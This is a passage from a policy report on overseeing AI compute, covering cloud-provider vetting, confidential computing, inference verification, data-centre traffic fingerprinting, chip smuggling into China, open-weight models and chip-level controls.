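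*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of this trade. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Software built around a model can also add to its abilities. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. A criminal could build something similar on rented chips, and the provider would see only that a customer was running a model.

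A provider would learn more by monitoring individual requests, but *Beyond Training* argues that this raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training does, because each request may contain somebody's medical question or business plan. It assessed 20 ways of overseeing models in use and found that 15 already had a basis in commercial technology. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

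### Rented chips and hosted models

What a provider can learn depends heavily on whether it rents out bare chips or hosts the model itself.

| Question | Customer rents chips | Customer uses a model the provider hosts |
|---|---|---|
| How much? | Yes, from the bill | Yes, for each account |
| What kind of work? | Usually, for large jobs | Yes, because the provider runs the model |
| Which model? | Not without the customer's code or a proof | Yes |
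| For what purpose? | Only what the customer says | Often, if the provider may read the requests |

A company that hosts a model can also filter requests, keep logs and compare accounts, which is how Anthropic found the resellers that were copying Claude. Banks have no equivalent, since a bank that processes a payment never sees the goods the money buys. But a customer can avoid the host's scrutiny by running an open-weight model on rented chips.

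A cloud provider may be unable to tell even the purpose of a training run on the chips it rents out. Heim and colleagues give the example of Executive Order 14110's special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Power readings can look much the same whether a model is being trained on DNA or on novels.

### Confidentiality and encryption in use

Providers could usually look at more of a customer's computing than they do. They control the machines, and a determined engineer could often copy what is in memory. Contracts and privacy commitments keep providers from looking, which is why Microsoft searched only its own business records when it investigated the Israeli military unit. Without such promises, customers would be reluctant to put a valuable model on a rival's chips. Privacy law also limits what a provider may tell the government.

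Encryption in use puts a technical barrier behind a provider's promise not to look at a customer's data. Ordinary encryption protects data while it is being sent or stored, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing does that work inside a protected part of the machine that the machine's owner cannot read. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) explains how this protects a user's request. Before sending anything, the user can check an attestation, a certificate signed by the hardware that identifies the code it is running. The request then travels in encrypted form to the protected machine, where only the approved code can read it.

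Hosts that work this way are still a small part of the market. Miller puts their share at 0.5 per cent or less of the traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts. But OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private requests of this kind, so the share could grow quickly. A host that adopted them fully would lose much of its advantage over a company renting out bare chips, unless it put its misuse filters inside the protected machine.

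The same technology could also help oversight. A customer could use an attestation to prove that it was running an approved model, or had run a particular safety test, without showing the provider its data. Monfared and colleagues are sceptical of relying on attestation. Researchers have broken Nvidia's version at low cost, and Nvidia says that it is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. An attestation also doesn't measure how much the customer uses the chip, because it only identifies the code.

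Power probes work despite the encryption because they measure the current a chip draws, not its data. But they may also expose the customer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters. Their own classifier worked nearly as well with only one in every 256 measurements, so an inspector could perhaps use a slower probe that reveals less.

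### Proving which model ran

Researchers have built several tools that would let a developer prove which model produced an answer. An auditor can repeat the calculation and compare the results, but chips round numbers slightly differently, so auditors have had to accept approximate matches, and a developer could hide things within that margin. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that an auditor with the right information about the original set-up can reproduce the output exactly, including the rounding errors. The paper's software imitates several kinds of Nvidia chip, so the auditor does not need identical hardware.

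*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit that allows for small differences between a company's answers and those of the model it claims to run. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, then asks the company to prove how large the differences were. A single answer reveals little, but over many requests the auditor can distinguish a cheaper substitute model from ordinary rounding.

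Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a developer commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that this model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies keep to agreed limits on the pace of AI development.

All three check only the answers that somebody asks about. A developer could pass every check while using its other chips for secret training, so an inspector would also need to account for the rest of the compute. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in combining these checks with that accounting to confirm that chips only run permitted models. This is arguably easier than checking that a training run stays within a limit. It also avoids the difficulty of overseeing use, because it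 requires knowing only which model is running, not what people do with it. However, it would rule out all training on those chips, whereas checking limits on training would let some continue.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

One way to account for all the compute is to record everything that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to do this without giving the inspector the operator's secrets.

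1. The device intercepts the traffic on every cable between the data centre and the outside world.
2. It turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recalculate from the original data but nobody can turn back into it.
3. The inspector keeps the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility.
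5. The facility repeats the declared computing and checks that the results match, without showing the inspector the data.

The inspector does not have to check much. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one false record in 3,200 random checks is:

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

The number of checks does not depend on the amount of traffic. But the operator has to store all the original data for as long as the agreement lasts, and somebody has to guard the building against hidden connections. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret computing out, but would not stop the computing itself. It does not check whether declared work is allowed, and it cannot detect undeclared data centres.

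Nobody had built the device when Cankaya and colleagues described it in June 2026. They expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues also considered recording random samples of the data moving between servers inside the building, which would show more of the computing itself. They judged that tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult.

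*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a simpler system, in which each AI company logs its own chip-hours by type of work and publishes the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that extra audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. But at a site the size of Abilene, with the equivalent of about a million H100s, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

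The most thorough solution would be a tamper-proof meter inside each chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that the meters would take another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. If the companies started now, the meters would be widespread enough between 2032 and 2034. Experts disagree on whether this can be done at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for hardware that rival states could trust, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

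## How much frontier computing passes through a cloud provider

A cloud provider can monitor only the chips it rents out, so a cloud checkpoint is useful only if frontier developers rent their chips. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Having so few owners could make oversight easier, but they may keep chips for their own work instead of renting them out.

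Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three main uses for these companies' chips: renting them to customers, supplying the companies' own AI laboratories, and running products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI does not know which use is the largest, and Meta has no cloud division. The 71 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how much computing goes to outside customers whom a provider could vet.

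### Who owns the chips that developers use

Looking at the leading developers one by one is more useful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them had at the end of 2025 for research, training and running models. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100.

| Developer | Best estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | Range | Who owns most of the chips |
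|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX, its parent |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

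Rented: 1.74 + 1.19 = 2.93 million

All five developers: 6.13 million

2.93 ÷ 6.13 ≈ 48%

About 48 per cent of these developers' computing therefore passes through a separate company that could vet them. The estimates are rough, and the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges give shares of 30 and 64 per cent. The true share is probably a little higher than 48 per cent because Meta also rents some computing. In March 2026 Meta agreed to buy $12 billion of computing from the cloud company Nebius, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (2026).

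Even when a developer rents its computing power, no single provider may see all of its work. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic built to send each job to whichever cloud and type of chip suits it best. Each provider therefore sees only part of Anthropic's work, even though Anthropic is not hiding anything. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough on the earlier assumptions to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six days. Amazon can therefore easily tell that Anthropic is a frontier customer, but a regulator that wanted to know Anthropic's total computing use would have to add up several companies' records.

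xAI used to be the only large independent developer that owned most of its compute, but its new parent, SpaceX, now rents some of it to rivals. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing through 2029. A scheme for cloud providers would therefore have to include companies with little experience of serving cloud customers.

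Anthropic also wants to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion. Anthropic will own little of these data centres, although news reports describe them as its own. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

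A company that leases out chips on this scale will know who its tenant is. But it may not keep the usage records that a cloud provider needs for billing, and a law written for "cloud providers" might not apply to it. Lawmakers could avoid this gap by placing the duty on whoever owns or operates a large cluster, whatever the contract is called.

### When the provider and the developer are one company

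Most customer checks are pointless when Google supplies chips to DeepMind, because Google already knows who owns the lab and what it wants them for. Of the four roles that Heim and colleagues gave providers, Google can still fill two, protecting its models from theft and keeping records of how much compute they use. To fill the other two, verifying and enforcing, it would have to check its own statements and cut off its own lab's compute.

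The problem extends to Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models. The three biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are therefore all developers as well as providers. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026.

Outsiders also have more difficulty measuring computing that no customer is billed for. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents from the electrical power it disclosed and 1.64 million from its reported spending on cloud services, so each figure supports the other. DeepMind has no cloud bill to check an estimate against. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents wide, which is more than its best estimate of Anthropic's total compute. A cluster of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two days.

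A government could require these companies to log their laboratories' chip-hours as if billing an outside customer, and have an independent auditor compare the logs with the companies' chip counts and electricity use. This rule would be sensible, but it would regulate the developer directly instead of using a cloud provider as a checkpoint. Bank supervisors likewise examine a bank's own dealings directly, because no correspondent bank can.

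### Computing inside China

American cloud rules do not reach a Chinese developer that uses chips in China. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Smugglers had brought in perhaps another 660,000. The total of about 1.9 million is only slightly more than OpenAI was using, and many Chinese companies share it, but it is still plenty for several of them to train frontier models.

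China cannot yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, because it cannot get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. It also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. This makes smuggled and rented Nvidia chips especially valuable to Chinese developers. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that these chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

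The remote access rule covers the rented chips but does little about those already smuggled into China. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents suggesting that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has been renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the documents, the servers belong to a drone distributor, which acquired them from part of an online alcohol business. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, Moonshot has a provider, but one with no reason to enforce American rules. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States has banned from export.

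#### Two estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the first, it added up the alleged cases, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total to allow for false allegations and failed attempts, and raised it on the assumption that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got 700,000. Combining the two produced the estimate of 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

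The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but nearly nine tenths of the first method's total comes from the alleged diversions involving Super Micro and Megaspeed. According to Grunewald, Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips. If so, the total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

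SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, November 2026) gives a higher estimate, that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. This excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. One way to convert the estimate to H100-equivalents is to use OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, when 1.9 gigawatts corresponded to 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

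1.5 ÷ 1.9 × 1.74 million ≈ 1.4 million H100-equivalents

That is more than twice Epoch AI's best estimate, though still within its range. Part of the difference may be timing, since Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025. The conversion also assumes that both companies measure power the same way. If SemiAnalysis counted only the power used by the chips and not by the servers around them, 1.5 gigawatts would represent nearly twice as many chips.

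The 1.5 gigawatt figure comes from a private SemiAnalysis model that tracks chips from the factory to their destination. Only subscribers can buy access to the model, so outsiders cannot check the figure. In December, Nanos and colleagues supported it with public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. The two totals can differ because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

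Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches are normal and that the customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. They suspect AI servers because equipment arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. They value the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If each unit cost $400,000 and held eight chips, the trade would include 220,000 chips. Epoch AI allows 2.1 kilowatts for a recent Nvidia chip and its share of the server, so these chips would draw about 0.46 gigawatts.

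The public evidence therefore supports less than a third of SemiAnalysis's figure. The rest may have arrived in earlier years or by other routes, and Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. Large-scale smuggling is well established, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure is best treated as one informed company's estimate.

### Why open-weight models weaken a training threshold

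A training threshold gives a provider one chance to examine a model's developer. If the developer then releases the model as open-weight, hardly any of the people who run it will use enough computing power to come near the threshold.

Open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 at its release a month earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind.

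Other measures give a slightly longer delay. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average since January 2026 at about four months on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. Developers may also have stronger closed models they have not released. But downloadable models are already useful for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that Kimi K3, an earlier version, could do many of the programming tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid business growth.

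Vetting the users of a closed model can therefore keep a new ability from dangerous people for only a few months, unless open-weight developers also withhold it. Governments could restrict the release of open-weight models, but according to Mozilla, the United States debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

#### Running a model on sixteen chips

Ergo shows how little compute a user needs. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter it uses.

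2 × 55 billion = 1.1 × 10^11 operations per token

10^26 ÷ (1.1 × 10^11) ≈ 9 × 10^14 tokens

A user would have to process about 900 trillion tokens to use as much compute as a training run at the 10^26 threshold. Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models for many customers, handles just over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If all its customers used a model like Ergo, together they would reach the threshold in about three weeks. One person who processed a billion tokens would use about a millionth of the threshold compute.

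The user also needs enough memory to hold the model. At one byte per parameter, Ergo needs 1,100 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so two standard servers with 16 chips between them would be enough. Renting them would cost 32 dollars an hour at the earlier price of two dollars per chip-hour. The remote access rule has a much lower limit than the training thresholds, but even that limit would let a Chinese company rent enough H100s abroad to run 47 copies of Ergo.

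Providers could still oversee much of this use. Most customers find it easier to pay a host such as Fireworks, which can filter their requests, than to manage their own servers. Anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model at once will also need enough chips to be noticed. Neither check would catch someone with a harmful purpose who needs only a few copies and can rent bare chips or buy a couple of servers.

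### Training across several sites

The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to keep them close together. Spreading a run over several sites makes little difference to oversight if one provider owns them all, because the chip-hours still appear on one customer's bill. Splitting a run between providers hides its size from each of them, and it makes workload classification less accurate, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

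No developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model across unrelated providers to avoid a threshold. Anthropic sends separate jobs to different clouds, but this is routine and much easier than dividing a single run. The risk that developers will split runs to avoid a threshold grows as the technology improves. Belfield (2024) acknowledges in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that his proposals for overseeing frontier AI would be "much less motivating" if developers no longer needed huge, visible facilities.

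### Duties on developers and controls in chips

Governments could instead regulate developers directly, or build controls into the chips. Each would cover some of the computing that cloud providers miss.

| Kind of computing | Vetting by cloud providers | Duties on developers | Controls in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic on rented chips | Covered | Covered, and providers' bills can confirm the figures | Covered, for new chips |
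| Google or Meta on their own chips | The company would vet itself | Covered, but mostly on the company's own figures | Covered, for new chips |
| A Chinese developer on smuggled chips | Missed | Missed, unless China has similar rules | Covered only if the chips have the control |
| A Chinese developer on Huawei chips | Missed | Missed, unless China has similar rules | Missed |
| An open-weight model on a few rented chips | The provider learns who the customer is, but not the purpose | Covered only before the model's release | The control would count operations, but not show their purpose |
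| One training run across several providers | Covered only if the providers compare records | Covered if the developer is honest | Covered if someone adds up the readings |

Belfield describes how duties on developers could grow in stages. A developer would first notify the government before a frontier training run, and later might have to show that the run was acceptably safe and wait for approval. It would have to protect its models from theft and let auditors check how it used its data centres. Finally, independent testers would examine each model, and a regulator could delay its release. Companies that refused to take part would not be allowed to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

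Having a regulator check models before release would address the main weakness of cloud vetting, because a regulator could examine Google as easily as Anthropic. It would also give safety decisions to people whose job is to make them. A check before release matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the parameters once people have downloaded them. A regulator also has less reason than a cloud provider to turn away a small developer, because it does not lose money on one.

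However, such duties depend on developers reporting honestly. None of the rules in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom has included an independent technical way to check developers' compute figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A developer that never notifies the government may also escape attention, whereas a cloud provider would notice a customer ordering 25,000 chips. The two approaches therefore work better together. Developers that own their data centres have no cloud bills to check their figures against, so auditors would have to verify them.

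Controls built into chips would not depend on who owned the data centre. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across a chip hold a usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand such circuits would add less than 1 per cent to the area of an H100. A second design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. This design is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips, but these are also the easiest to tamper with.

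A smuggled chip with a working control would become useless once its allowance ran out. But the control would not affect Huawei's chips or chips already in use, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. On the estimate cited earlier, the meters that such controls need would not be widespread until between 2032 and 2034, and Chinese manufacturers may have more to offer by then.

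Licensed chips would also give whoever issued the licences the power to shut down data centres in other countries. European critics objected when the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report large training runs, so they would probably object more strongly to this power. An attacker who stole the keys used to sign licences could unlock restricted chips. Buyers who worried about either risk would have another reason to choose Chinese chips, which would leave American regulators with less control than before.

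Belfield also proposes a simpler measure, a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number and records each change of owner, with random inspections to confirm that the chips are where they should be. It would need no new chip designs, so governments could start with the next shipment. Malaysia had to ask the United States for a list of importers, which a registry would provide. Inspectors could not use the registry to find out who is renting a chip or what they are doing with it, but they could use it to decide which data centres to visit, including those with no cloud customers.
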